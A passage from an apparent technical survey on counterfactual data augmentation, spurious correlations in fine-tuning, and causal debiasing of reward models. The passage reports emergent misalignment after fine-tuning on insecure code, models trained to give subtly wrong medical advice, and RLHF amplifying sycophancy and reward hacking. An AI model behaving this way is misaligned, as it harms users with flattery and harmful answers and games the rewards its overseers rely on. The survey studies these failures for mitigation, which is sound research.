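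Swapping gender in a sentence about a real person, such as Ada Lovelace, can produce a grammatical but false sentence. A classifier can still learn from a false sentence if the label is right, but a generator learns to write the falsehood. Tokpo and Calders noticed that ChatGPT often left the names of public figures unchanged when asked to swap gender. They point out that this sometimes made the text inconsistent but may also keep it factually accurate.

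### When the rest of the sentence has to agree

In Spanish, changing an engineer's gender affects most of the sentence. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", which changes four of the six words. In Hebrew the verbs change as well.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, solved much of this problem without any examples of correctly converted sentences. Their program analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must change, and then writes the new forms. The third step uses a probability model over grammatical tags such as "masculine singular":

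Pr(tags) ∝ Π φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

The product runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, where mᵢ is the tag of word i. The factor ψ, learned from ordinary sentences, is high if the two tags agree in the way the language requires. The factor φ is greater than 1 if a word keeps its original tag and equals 1 otherwise, so the program changes a word only when the gain from better agreement outweighs the loss in φ.

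Native speakers converted 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand for comparison. The scores in the table cover changes to every word except the noun whose gender was set at the start.

| | Spanish, fixed rules | Spanish, learned model | Hebrew, fixed rules | Hebrew, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 97.0 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 87.1 |
| Recall | 51.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 | 62.4 |
| F1 | 67.2 | 82.3 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
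| Correct word forms | 86.3 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 86.8 |

The learned model still missed a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. It can make "ingeniero" feminine in "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer) but leave "escritor" masculine, because it does not link both nouns to the same man. It also cannot distinguish "alemán" meaning a German man from "alemán" meaning the German language.

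Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages, with and without augmentation. They compared how likely each model was to begin a sentence with a masculine phrase, such as "the good engineer", and with its feminine equivalent. Augmentation shrank the difference in log-probability by an average factor of 2.5, from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

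For "el ingeniero bueno" and "la ingeniera buena", the difference in log-likelihood fell from 3.7 to 2.0. If these are natural logarithms, the masculine phrase went from about 40 times as likely as the feminine one to about 7 times. Simple word swapping left the difference at 3.8 and made the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" more likely than the correct masculine phrase.

The paper's abstract says that the method does not reduce grammaticality, but in the results grammaticality sometimes improved and sometimes fell. Outside Hebrew, it fell less than with simple swapping. The test also covers only short openings with four adjectives, so a model could pass it and still give male and female engineers different careers in the sentences that follow.

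### What a swapped copy says about cause and effect

Let g stand for the gender words in a text and r for everything else in it. With two genders and a perfect swap, adding a copy of every text gives a new distribution

p′(g, r) = ½ p(g, r) + ½ p(g*, r) = ½ p(r)

where g* is the opposite gender. It follows that p′(r | g) = p(r), so gender no longer predicts anything else in the text.

Suppose a collection has 100 biographies of nurses, 90 of women and 10 of men. Of these, 27 of the women's biographies (30%) and 1 of the men's (10%) mention children. After augmentation, there are 100 biographies of each gender, and 28 of each mention children.

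Whether 28% is the effect of an intervention depends on why the original figures differed. The women's biographies may have come mostly from a magazine that asks about families and the men's from a professional directory, with gender making no difference within each source. In that case, the source is a confounder, and backdoor adjustment would also give 28% for both genders. Augmentation gives the same figure even if nobody recorded the source, which is a considerable advantage over the methods in the previous section.

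But perhaps female nurses more often interrupt their careers to raise children, and their biographies report it. Gender then affects the text through a mediator, the career interruption. Intervening on a nurse's gender would change how often the biography mentions children, so giving both genders the same 28% rate misstates that effect. The same error occurred in the example of reviews about drinks and service.

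A swapped corpus therefore matches the result of an intervention only if the person's gender affects only the gender words in the text. If gender affects anything else in the text, augmentation removes that effect along with the confounding. A developer may want this, as with the biographies in the previous section.

The argument also depends on the program changing every sign of gender. If it changes pronouns but not names, a name like "Laura" still predicts occupation even though pronouns no longer do.

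Some procedures achieve even less, because they balance only the total number of words for each group. Görge and colleagues measure imbalance with a score that, for M groups, is

DR = ½ Σᵢ | countᵢ / total − 1/M |

A corpus with 90 sentences saying "he is an engineer" and 10 saying "she is a nurse" has a score of 0.4. The program converts sentences about the over-represented group, so it might change 40 of the "he is an engineer" sentences to "she is an engineer". The score falls to zero, with 50 male and 40 female engineers, but every nurse is still a woman. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence would have produced male nurses too.

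Unlike simple swapping, Görge and colleagues' program finds explicit stereotypes and deletes the strongest ones before converting anything. Otherwise, it would balance a sentence about women being bad drivers by adding an equally false one about men.

### Edits that teach the wrong lesson

Flipping the label carries a different risk. Everything an editor leaves unchanged appears under both labels, so a model learns to ignore it, even if it matters. Joshi and He studied this with natural language inference, a task in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "the two children are eating something" follows from a picture caption about a woman whose two children are eating pizza. An editor could create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If the editors only change verbs, the model learns to ignore numbers.

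In a small mathematical model, augmentation does worse than no augmentation if editors change too few of the relevant features. Suppose the features that determine the label have a total strength of 1, the spurious features also have a strength of 1, and editors change a share s of the features that determine the label. Joshi and He state that augmentation does worse if s is below about 0.77. Their assumptions seem to give a lower threshold of 0.5, because the error works out at 1/2 − s/(1 + s) with augmentation and 1/6 without.

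To see whether this happens in practice, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type. They trained the language model RoBERTa on 700 original sentence pairs and 700 edited pairs that all had the same type of edit. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns show accuracy on test pairs with each type of edit.

| Type of edit in training | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
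|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Models did well on the type of edit they were trained on, but often did worse than the comparison model on other types. Repeated runs varied by up to about five points, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but a drop from 69.3% to 55.0% is hard to explain by chance. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, probably because they include many kinds of change.

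Mixing the types helped, even when the total number of examples stayed the same. But on a different collection of sentence pairs, the full set of edits was better than unedited data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. The benefit also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, while the better-trained RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

The edits also strengthened a known spurious correlation between negation words and contradiction. Sentences with "no" or "not" were already mostly contradictions in the original data, because inserting "not" is an easy way to contradict something, and the editors did the same. On test pairs where a negation word appeared without a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%, and on an artificial test of the same weakness it fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. The edits also strengthened the link between shared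 words and a "follows" label, but Joshi and He could not show any resulting harm, because models trained on either kind of data already scored below 10% on the relevant test.

Part of the problem is that a review or caption can be reversed in many ways, and each copy contains only one. When two workers revised the same film review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. Automatic methods can produce more variety. *CORE* (2022) retrieves sentences from other reviews to guide its edits, and *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) deliberately allows larger changes than the minimum. However, minimal edits were meant to make it clear what the original and its copy have in common, and larger changes make that harder to say.

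### Automatic rewriting

FairFlow is designed to avoid both the handmade word list and the grammatical errors that come from swapping words with it. A user supplies one pair, such as "she" and "he". The program finds other gendered words in a large corpus, generates a counterpart for each, and swaps them. A language model marks words that look out of place in the result, and another model, BART, replaces them. Tokpo and Calders then fine-tune BART on the pairs of original and corrected texts so that it can rewrite new texts on its own.

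They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower for text that another language model predicts more accurately. They measured bias by training a classifier on each dataset and comparing how often it correctly recognised positive cases for men and for women. A gap of 0 means the two rates are equal.

| | Perplexity, biographies | Perplexity, online comments | Gap, biographies | Gap, online comments |
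|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 41.0 | 69.7 | 0.133 | 0.120 |
| Word-list swap | 43.5 | 76.4 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| Word list with corrections | 42.8 | 65.8 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Fully automatic FairFlow | 39.9 | 64.0 | 0.057 | 0.040 |

Correcting the errors made the copies more fluent and reduced bias slightly further. Automating the word list made them even more fluent but reduced bias less, especially in online comments, where it changed the apparent gender of only 70.7% of the texts, compared with 79.0% for the simple swap. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of quality. FairFlow's biographies scored better than the human originals, which may only mean that they were more conventional.

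When Tokpo and Calders fine-tuned BART on uncorrected swaps, it reproduced the errors in them. This supports the worry that a generator will imitate bad copies, but the bias results all come from classifiers, so they don't show what a generator trained on FairFlow's copies would write.

Parihar and colleagues designed Context-CDA for language models. It swaps the gender words in a collection of news commentary, then asks Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rephrase each sentence with more context. It filters the results by having the smaller model, the one to be debiased, rephrase each sentence several times. A sentence counts as uncertain if these rephrasings differ widely in meaning, and the method discards the most uncertain 30%.

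The main test, StereoSet, compares the probabilities a model gives to prepared sentences. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotypical version a higher probability than the opposite one, so 50 means no overall tendency toward either. The language score is the percentage in which it gives a meaningful sentence a higher probability than a meaningless one.

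| | GPT-2, stereotype | GPT-2, language | BERT, stereotype | BERT, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 63.2 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| Word-list swap | 57.3 | 69.6 | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Context-CDA | 56.1 | 75.3 | 57.8 | 78.7 |

Plain swapping lowered GPT-2's language ability score by about eight points, and Context-CDA recovered most of them. Context-CDA reduced bias only slightly more than plain swapping did. On a second test, CrowS-Pairs, GPT-2 scored slightly closer to 50 with plain swapping (50.0) than with Context-CDA (50.8), although the paper reports that its method performed best on every such measure.

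Parihar and colleagues come closest to testing generated text when they examine GPT-2's next-word predictions. They took the twenty most likely words from a list of about 200 gendered words. Before debiasing, the most common result was 7 male and 13 female words, and afterwards it was 8 and 12. The original skew was towards female words, although the paper describes the change as reducing a skew towards male ones. The change is small, and they did not have GPT-2 write passages to assess.

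Parihar and colleagues compare the debiased models with an untouched model, but the debiased models had all received extra training on news text, and the Context-CDA ones had also learned from a larger model's prose. Some of the change could therefore come from the extra training alone. Training one copy on the original news text and another on rephrased text without the gender swap would have separated these effects. Görge and colleagues criticise the field for neglecting the effect of fine-tuning itself. When they fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on debiased data, the models did not consistently improve on bias benchmarks.

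Results from different papers are also hard to combine because "counterfactual data augmentation" refers to different procedures. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) uses it as a baseline, but trains on StereoSet's anti-stereotypical sentences. This pushes a model towards the opposite of the stereotype, whereas adding a swapped copy of every sentence pushes it towards balance.

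### Swapped prompts and free answers

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested training on swapped prompts with open-ended answers. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in gender (female or male) or race (black or white), and labelled each pair by whether the difference should, should not, or may affect the answer.

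For pairs where it should not, they want the two prompts x and x′ to satisfy

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

Here Y is the model's answer, and H(Y) stands for its recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. This requirement allows names and pronouns to differ, so it is more reasonable for a generator than the strict invariance that Veitch and colleagues define for classifiers. No program can compute H for arbitrary text, so Demir and colleagues used indirect measures.

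They trained a model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, a reward model (a model trained on human preferences) scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Every prompt about a woman was paired with a matching prompt about a man, so the prompts were balanced, but this ordinary training still widened the differences between groups. It produced a larger gap in yes-or-no decisions than any of the four alternative methods, and the lowest consistency scores for free-form answers.

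The likely reason is that balancing the prompts could not correct bias in the target. Keeping the label in step 3 normally gives both copies the same target, but here the reward model set the target, and it gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person.

Demir and colleagues therefore added terms that compare the two prompts. One term made the model's next-word probabilities similar for both prompts. It did well on tests with fixed answer choices but much worse in free text, where the two answers began alike and then diverged, often with short remarks about the person's race or gender. The best method rewrote each answer for the other group and compared the scores of the two versions under the same prompt. Its remaining faults were mostly unnecessary comments and disclaimers.

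All four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. Three language models scored the free-form answers, so the results depend on what those models can detect. Still, the failure of next-word matching is a good reason to distrust any claim about generated text based only on sentence probabilities, including the claims made for Context-CDA.

### Cost and combinations

Carefully edited copies are expensive. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per revision, and each film review took about five minutes to revise. The whole project, including a larger set of edited sentence pairs, cost $10,778. Joshi and He cite one study that found edited examples helped only if they were much cheaper to produce than new ones, and another that found the two cost about the same. Large language models can now do the rewriting, but someone still has to check the copies when factual accuracy matters.

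Each feature also needs its own rules. Gender is the easiest in English because most gendered words have an obvious counterpart, though most of these studies cover only men and women. Religion is harder. Tokpo and Calders asked for a Muslim version of a sentence about a man who "converted from Orthodoxy to Roman Catholicism" in 1579. Llama-3-8B generated a sentence in which he converted from Islam to Islam. FairFlow's version, in which he converted from Orthodoxy to Sunni Islam, is fluent but replaces a historical fact with an invented one.

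The number of copies multiplies when several features vary at once. Görge and colleagues use two categories for gender, three for age and five for religion, so a sentence that mentions all three for one person has 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 versions. Zmigrod and colleagues write a separate sentence for every combination of genders, which gives eight versions of a sentence about three people. Varying all three features for each of those people would give 30³ = 27,000 versions. Swapping one feature at a time keeps the number of copies manageable, but it can leave associations with particular combinations, such as older Muslim women, in the data. Adding copies also doesn't remove a link to a feature that nobody identified, such as the paragraph numbers in the human rights cases.

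## Fine-tuning and preference training of large language models

Developers often fail to foresee which features a model will pick up after pretraining, so they would not know which ones to swap. In 2025, for example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure computer code, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) explain it as a spurious correlation. Their method, GRASP, searches for the unwanted feature without a label for it.

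### One slant in every example

In their causal diagram, the curator's intent C influences two things in every training example, the task T and a slant S. The insecure code came from a language model with instructions to hide the vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would. Each example therefore teaches a model how to write vulnerable code and also how a malicious author writes. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a mixture over the personas p that the model might adopt:

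P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

A pretrained model's persona depends on the prompt, so the model answers a child's question as a teacher would. When fine-tuning makes a malicious persona more likely, it does so for every prompt, including prompts about ethics or history.

Betley and colleagues provide the best evidence that the curator's intent matters. When they kept the insecure code but framed it as teaching material, the broad misalignment did not appear.

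Calling C a confounder needs some care, though, because every example in the insecure-code data has the same task and the same slant, just as D(J) doesn't vary in the lending archive. The association appears only when these examples are compared with the much wider range of pretraining text, where insecure code presumably comes from students and careless programmers as well as malicious ones.

### Finding the slant in the weight update

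GRASP relies on how fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers it computes with. A common method called LoRA leaves each large weight matrix alone and learns a small correction ΔW to add to it. This correction is roughly proportional to the sum of the gradients gᵢ, where gᵢ is the change that example i calls for. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that each gradient has two parts:

gᵢ = αᵢ · u_S v_Sᵀ + (task part of example i)

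The vector v_S picks out a signal in the matrix's input, and u_S is the resulting change in the output. Both are the same for every example, and only the strength αᵢ varies.

Suppose 100 documents about personal finance each push a model's weights 1 unit towards a right-leaning tone and 2 units towards knowledge of the document's own topic. If the documents are split equally among 25 topics, and the topics push in unrelated directions, the total is 100 units towards the tone but only 8 towards each topic, even though each document pushed less towards the tone than towards its topic.

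A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the strongest direction u₁v₁ᵀ in ΔW. The paper proves that

|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖ / (ᾱ√r) − (sampling error)

The left side equals 1 if the strongest direction is exactly the slant. On the right, ᾱ is the average strength of the slant, ‖μ_T‖ is the size of the average task gradient, and r is the number of roughly equal directions the task is spread across. The sampling error shrinks as the number of examples grows. In the finance example, ᾱ = 1, ‖μ_T‖ = 0.4 and r = 25, so the left side is at least 0.84 before accounting for sampling error.

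The result therefore holds only if the slant is consistent, the task is varied, and the slant produces a much larger average gradient than the task does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues defend the last requirement by arguing that a pretrained model can already give some financial advice but does not predict that all such advice will have the same political slant, so the slant causes larger errors and larger gradients.

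GRASP then works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way to obtain ΔW.
2. Compute u₁ and v₁ for each adapted matrix, and discard ΔW.
3. Fine-tune the pretrained model again, subtracting from every gradient its component along u₁v₁ᵀ:

g ← g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩ u₁v₁ᵀ

With GRASP, a document that would have pushed the model 1 unit towards the unwanted tone and 2 units towards mortgages pushes it only towards mortgages. Earlier methods deleted the tone's direction from the model's internal activations, which also removed whatever the pretrained model used that direction for. GRASP only stops fine-tuning from adding to it, so the model should still be able to write a right-leaning speech on request.

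### Political drift from financial advice

The most realistic of the three experiments used documents from 43 finance forums on Reddit. GPT-4o labelled the politics of 16,358 documents, of which 2,385 leaned right. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues combined the right-leaning documents with 1,022 neutral ones, so that 70% of the training data leaned right, and fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They collected 600 continuations of prompts about political subjects such as immigration and gun control. GPT-4o scored each one as 1 (right-leaning), 0 (left-leaning) or 0.5 (neutral or mixed). It also rated 150 answers to personal finance questions for substance, on a scale from 0 to 5.

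| | Right-leaning score | Financial content |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Direction deleted from activations during fine-tuning | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Direction deleted from activations when generating | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP prevented 55% of the drift. The ordinary fine-tuned model continued a sentence about the proper role of government with "some legislators are trying to force all Americans into socialism". The GRASP model's continuation was about security and the freedom to earn a living, without accusing anyone.

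The paper calls the score a probability of a right-leaning answer, but neutral answers count as half. The original model's answers therefore leaned left on average, and ordinary fine-tuning moved them close to the middle of the scale. This change is still unintended, because fine-tuning on financial advice is not meant to alter a model's answers about gun control. With 600 continuations, each score could have a standard error of up to 0.02, so GRASP's lead over deleting the direction during generation is uncertain.

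The content scores are harder to reconcile with the claim that GRASP preserves the task. A score of 0.99 is better than 0.77, but the original model scored 1.69, so every kind of fine-tuning made the financial advice worse. A developer who wanted substantive advice without political drift would have done better to use the original model without fine-tuning.

Insecure code is a better test of GRASP because fine-tuning did teach the model that task. Fine-tuning raised the share of tests in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote vulnerable code from 39.9% to 93.9%. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to 4.0% of general questions, or 59.1% counting incoherent answers. GRASP reduced both of these figures to zero. The GRASP model wrote vulnerable code in 86.2% of tests after two passes through the data, about as many passes as in ordinary fine-tuning, and needed a third pass to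 reach 92.3%.

In the last experiment, a small model learned from 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers on other subjects from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from about 20 to about 4 of the 800 general answers per model. The rating for how closely the model followed its instructions to give bad medical advice stayed at 2.28 out of 5.

### When the task is simple

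Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose data that plausibly fit their assumptions, so all three datasets cover many topics. If the 100 finance documents were all about one topic, they would push the model 200 units towards that topic and 100 towards the tone. The strongest direction would then be the task, so GRASP would remove the task and leave the tone. Training a model to answer in French, or always in two sentences, might cause the same problem, since every example calls for much the same change.

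For the one-topic case, the formula guarantees only a match of at least −3, which is no guarantee. The paper calls this "a feature, not a bug", because the theorem does not apply where its assumptions fail. But the algorithm still runs in those cases, and because every weight update has a strongest direction, step 3 removes that direction whether it represents a slant or the task.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest checking that the strongest direction is clearly stronger than the next. On average it was 2.3 times as strong in the medical experiment and 2.8 times as strong in the political one. If no direction stands out, GRASP is unsuitable. If one does, it could reflect either a slant or a simple task, so the developer has to remove it and test whether performance on the task drops. Confirming that a slant is gone also requires a test for that particular slant, so someone still has to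 guess what it might be.

GRASP also cannot find an association that the model already learned in pretraining. For example, if the model already predicts that nurses are women, biographies in which they are would produce only small gradients, so the stereotype would remain.

### Letters in place of events

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) describes CAPT, a method that changes the input and is meant to counteract associations from pretraining. It is for reasoning problems whose answers should depend on logical structure, not subject matter. In a problem in the style of CLadder, a causal reasoning benchmark, an alarm might ring with a probability of 51% if the husband sets it and 42% if he does not, and the question is whether setting the alarm makes it more likely to ring. A model could answer from general knowledge of alarm clocks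 without using the numbers.

The causal diagram for such problems is

E → X ← S → Y

The events E and the logical structure S together produce the prompt X, but only S determines the answer Y. The prompt is a collider. A model always works from a given prompt, and holding a collider fixed can make its causes correlate. Gui and Ji argue that the events then carry information about the logic, and through it about the answer. They write the model's prediction as

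P(Y | X) = Σ_{e,s} P(Y | s) · P(s | X) · P(e | X, s)

and blame the last factor for the bias. This cannot be right as it stands. For any given s, the probabilities P(e | X, s) add up to 1, so the factor drops out. What remains is Σ_s P(Y | s) · P(s | X), which is exactly the formula they give for an unbiased model.

If a prompt states its logic clearly, a perfect reader does not need the events. A more plausible explanation is that models learn the logic imperfectly, from texts in which familiar events usually lead to familiar conclusions. The headline generator failed in a similar way when the article and the control code conflicted.

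CAPT can work under either explanation. GPT-4o-mini replaces the events in a problem with placeholders, and a program assigns each placeholder a random capital letter. The alarm problem becomes a question about whether A = 1 makes B = 1 more likely. Because the letters change at random between problems, no letter can predict an answer. CAPT converts problems this way during both fine-tuning and use.

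Gui and Ji fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on CLadder and on PrOntoQA, a benchmark of deduction from stated rules. They trained only on problems about familiar events, but also tested on problems with events rearranged to contradict common sense and problems with made-up words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models that learned to write out their reasoning.

| | Familiar | Rearranged | Made-up words |
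|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples, ordinary | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples, CAPT | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data, ordinary | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data, CAPT | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |
| CLadder, 100 examples, ordinary | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| CLadder, 100 examples, CAPT | 76.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| CLadder, 90% of the data, ordinary | 95.4 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
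| CLadder, 90% of the data, CAPT | 93.1 | 94.6 | 88.6 |

On PrOntoQA, ordinary fine-tuning with far more data raised accuracy on rearranged problems by only about three points, presumably because the extra examples were also about familiar events. CAPT reached 93.0%. On CLadder, CAPT helped only when data were scarce. Familiarity seems to matter little there, since GPT-4o-mini did no better on familiar problems than on rearranged ones before any fine-tuning. The gain with 100 examples may therefore come from simpler wording rather than from removing a bias.

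Gui and Ji write that CAPT lowers performance on familiar problems by at most 3%. That holds with the full data, but with 100 examples the loss on PrOntoQA was 12 points. Part of this loss may be harmless, since a model that can use familiar events as a shortcut will score higher wherever the shortcut works. They also say their small model outperforms larger ones, but GPT-4o-mini has to rewrite every problem for it first.

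The method suits reasoning problems because replacing the events with letters doesn't change the right answer. Prose usually depends on the details that would be replaced. If "a review of a noisy bar" becomes "a review of an A with property B", the generator has nothing left to write about. In a lending case, letters could replace the parties' names, but the program would still need information on whether the second defendant is a guarantor or a spouse. Gui and Ji tested only problems with yes-or-no answers, and they warn that CAPT may suppress useful context in tasks that depend on understanding a text.

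### How preference training amplifies a habit

Most chat models also go through preference training. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Developers then train the generator to produce text that scores highly without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If people tend to choose answers that are long, neatly formatted or in agreement with them, the reward model learns to score answers with these features higher, and the generator learns to produce them.

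Training can strengthen such a habit considerably. The standard objective is to maximise the average score minus β times a measure of how far the generator has moved from the original model. In the exact solution, the original probability of an answer with score r is multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 20% of a model's answers open with "Yes, you are right", and the reward model gives these answers a bonus of 2β. The odds of the phrase, initially 1 to 4, are multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4, so 65% of answers now open with it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of shift towards agreement, both in training and in *best-of-N*, where a program generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

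*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of spurious correlation, using a simplified model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features. Preferred answers may be longer on average, so that length predicts the winner directly. Or more accurate answers may tend to be longer, so that the model gives length some of the weight that should go to accuracy. Both patterns are properties of the population that the comparisons come from, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help.

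### Penalising scores that depend on a feature

Counterfactual invariance, which Veitch and colleagues defined for classifiers, fits a reward model better than it fits a generator, because a reward model returns a single number. If the irrelevant feature z is length, an answer should get the same score at 50 words as it would have had at 100. The trouble is that the 100-word version usually does not exist. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive consequences of invariance that researchers can check in ordinary data, and these depend on the causal structure:

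- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a confounder links the label to z, then the scores must be independent of z overall.
- If the label causes the text, as when a customer's opinion determines what the review says, then the scores must be independent of z among texts with the same label.

Independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because it concerns groups of texts and not what would happen to an individual text. The two conditions are usually incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one may discard useful information.

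Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, turned this into a penalty for reward models. They sort answers into bins by the unwanted feature, for example by length, and add a term to the training loss that grows when the scores in different bins are distributed differently:

L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + λ Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions. The penalty sums this distance over all pairs of bins, and λ sets its weight. The *unconditional* version compares all answers, while the *conditional* version compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

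To test the penalty on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues built 1,727 examples in which a user suggests an answer but is unsure. They put "Yes, you are right" in front of the preferred response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. They then trained Llama-3 8B with each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 responses for 92.7% of the prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional one to 19.8%.

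The conditional penalty probably did better because of how the data were made. A perfect reward model, scoring only the quality of the answer, would give high scores to 80% of the responses with the phrase and 20% of those without it. The unconditional penalty would penalize this difference, but the conditional penalty would not, because preferred responses with and without the phrase would score equally well.

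But the measure may overstate the improvement. If every response had a 96.8% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it for about 20% of prompts. The reported 19.8% therefore means the phrase could appear in anywhere from 20% to 98% of the responses. The users in these examples also always suggest the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment tests whether a model can drop a stock phrase, which is easier than contradicting a user who is wrong.

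With a stronger penalty on length, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher. In another experiment, models learned to label reviews as positive or negative from training data in which every positive review involved the same concept. On film reviews that mentioned comedy, the conditional penalty lowered the bias score from 20.1 to 8.0, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.4%. The unconditional penalty lowered bias only to 12.4 but raised accuracy to 89.5%. On Yelp reviews, the conditional penalty did well on both bias and accuracy. A reviewer's opinion causes the text in both datasets, so one could not have predicted this difference from the causal structure alone.

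Wang and colleagues also tested yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. The average discrimination score fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. However, Demir and colleagues found that a model can do well on decisions like these and still treat groups differently in free text.

Demir and colleagues raise another difficulty that applies to this penalty. Bradley–Terry training compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the training loss, and scores for different prompts have no common scale. A penalty that pools scores across prompts may therefore act partly on arbitrary differences between prompts.

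*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average score for mathematical answers hardly varied with length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03). The comparison used only preferred answers, as the conditional penalty does. This restriction is sensible because, across all answers, longer solutions might really be correct more often.

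### Edited answers and ties

A penalty requires someone to choose the feature that should not matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Crome, that instead has a language model list the qualities of a good answer to a given question, such as accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites an existing answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The approach is similar to Kaushik and colleagues' editing of film reviews.

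To teach the reward model what to ignore, the program takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so they count as a tie, even if one is longer or better formatted. The training loss is

L = −Σ log σ(r_better − r_worse) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

where the second sum runs over the tied pairs and contributes least to the loss when r₁ = r₂.

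Nobody has to list the misleading features, but the language model still has to decide which qualities matter. If it includes thoroughness, longer answers can still be favoured. Edits also rarely change only one feature, a problem that RATE, covered later, tries to correct for. The paper's theoretical result assumes that changing a relevant quality leaves the irrelevant features unchanged, but Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an answer whose length changes with its clarity. They use the unrelated questions partly to deal with such cases.

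On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, a 9-billion-parameter Crome model scored 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. Most of the gain over RRM was in safety and reasoning. In some versions of the experiment, Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions. When the researchers reworded the test items or added irrelevant text, Crome was better for 21 of 23 kinds of change, although it had not trained on any of them.

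Srivastava and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to test how the choice of reward model affects generated text. Gemma-2-9B generated N answers to each of 2,985 prompts, each reward model selected one answer per prompt, and GPT-4 compared the selections.

| N | Crome's pick better | Ordinary reward model's pick better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% |
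| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% |

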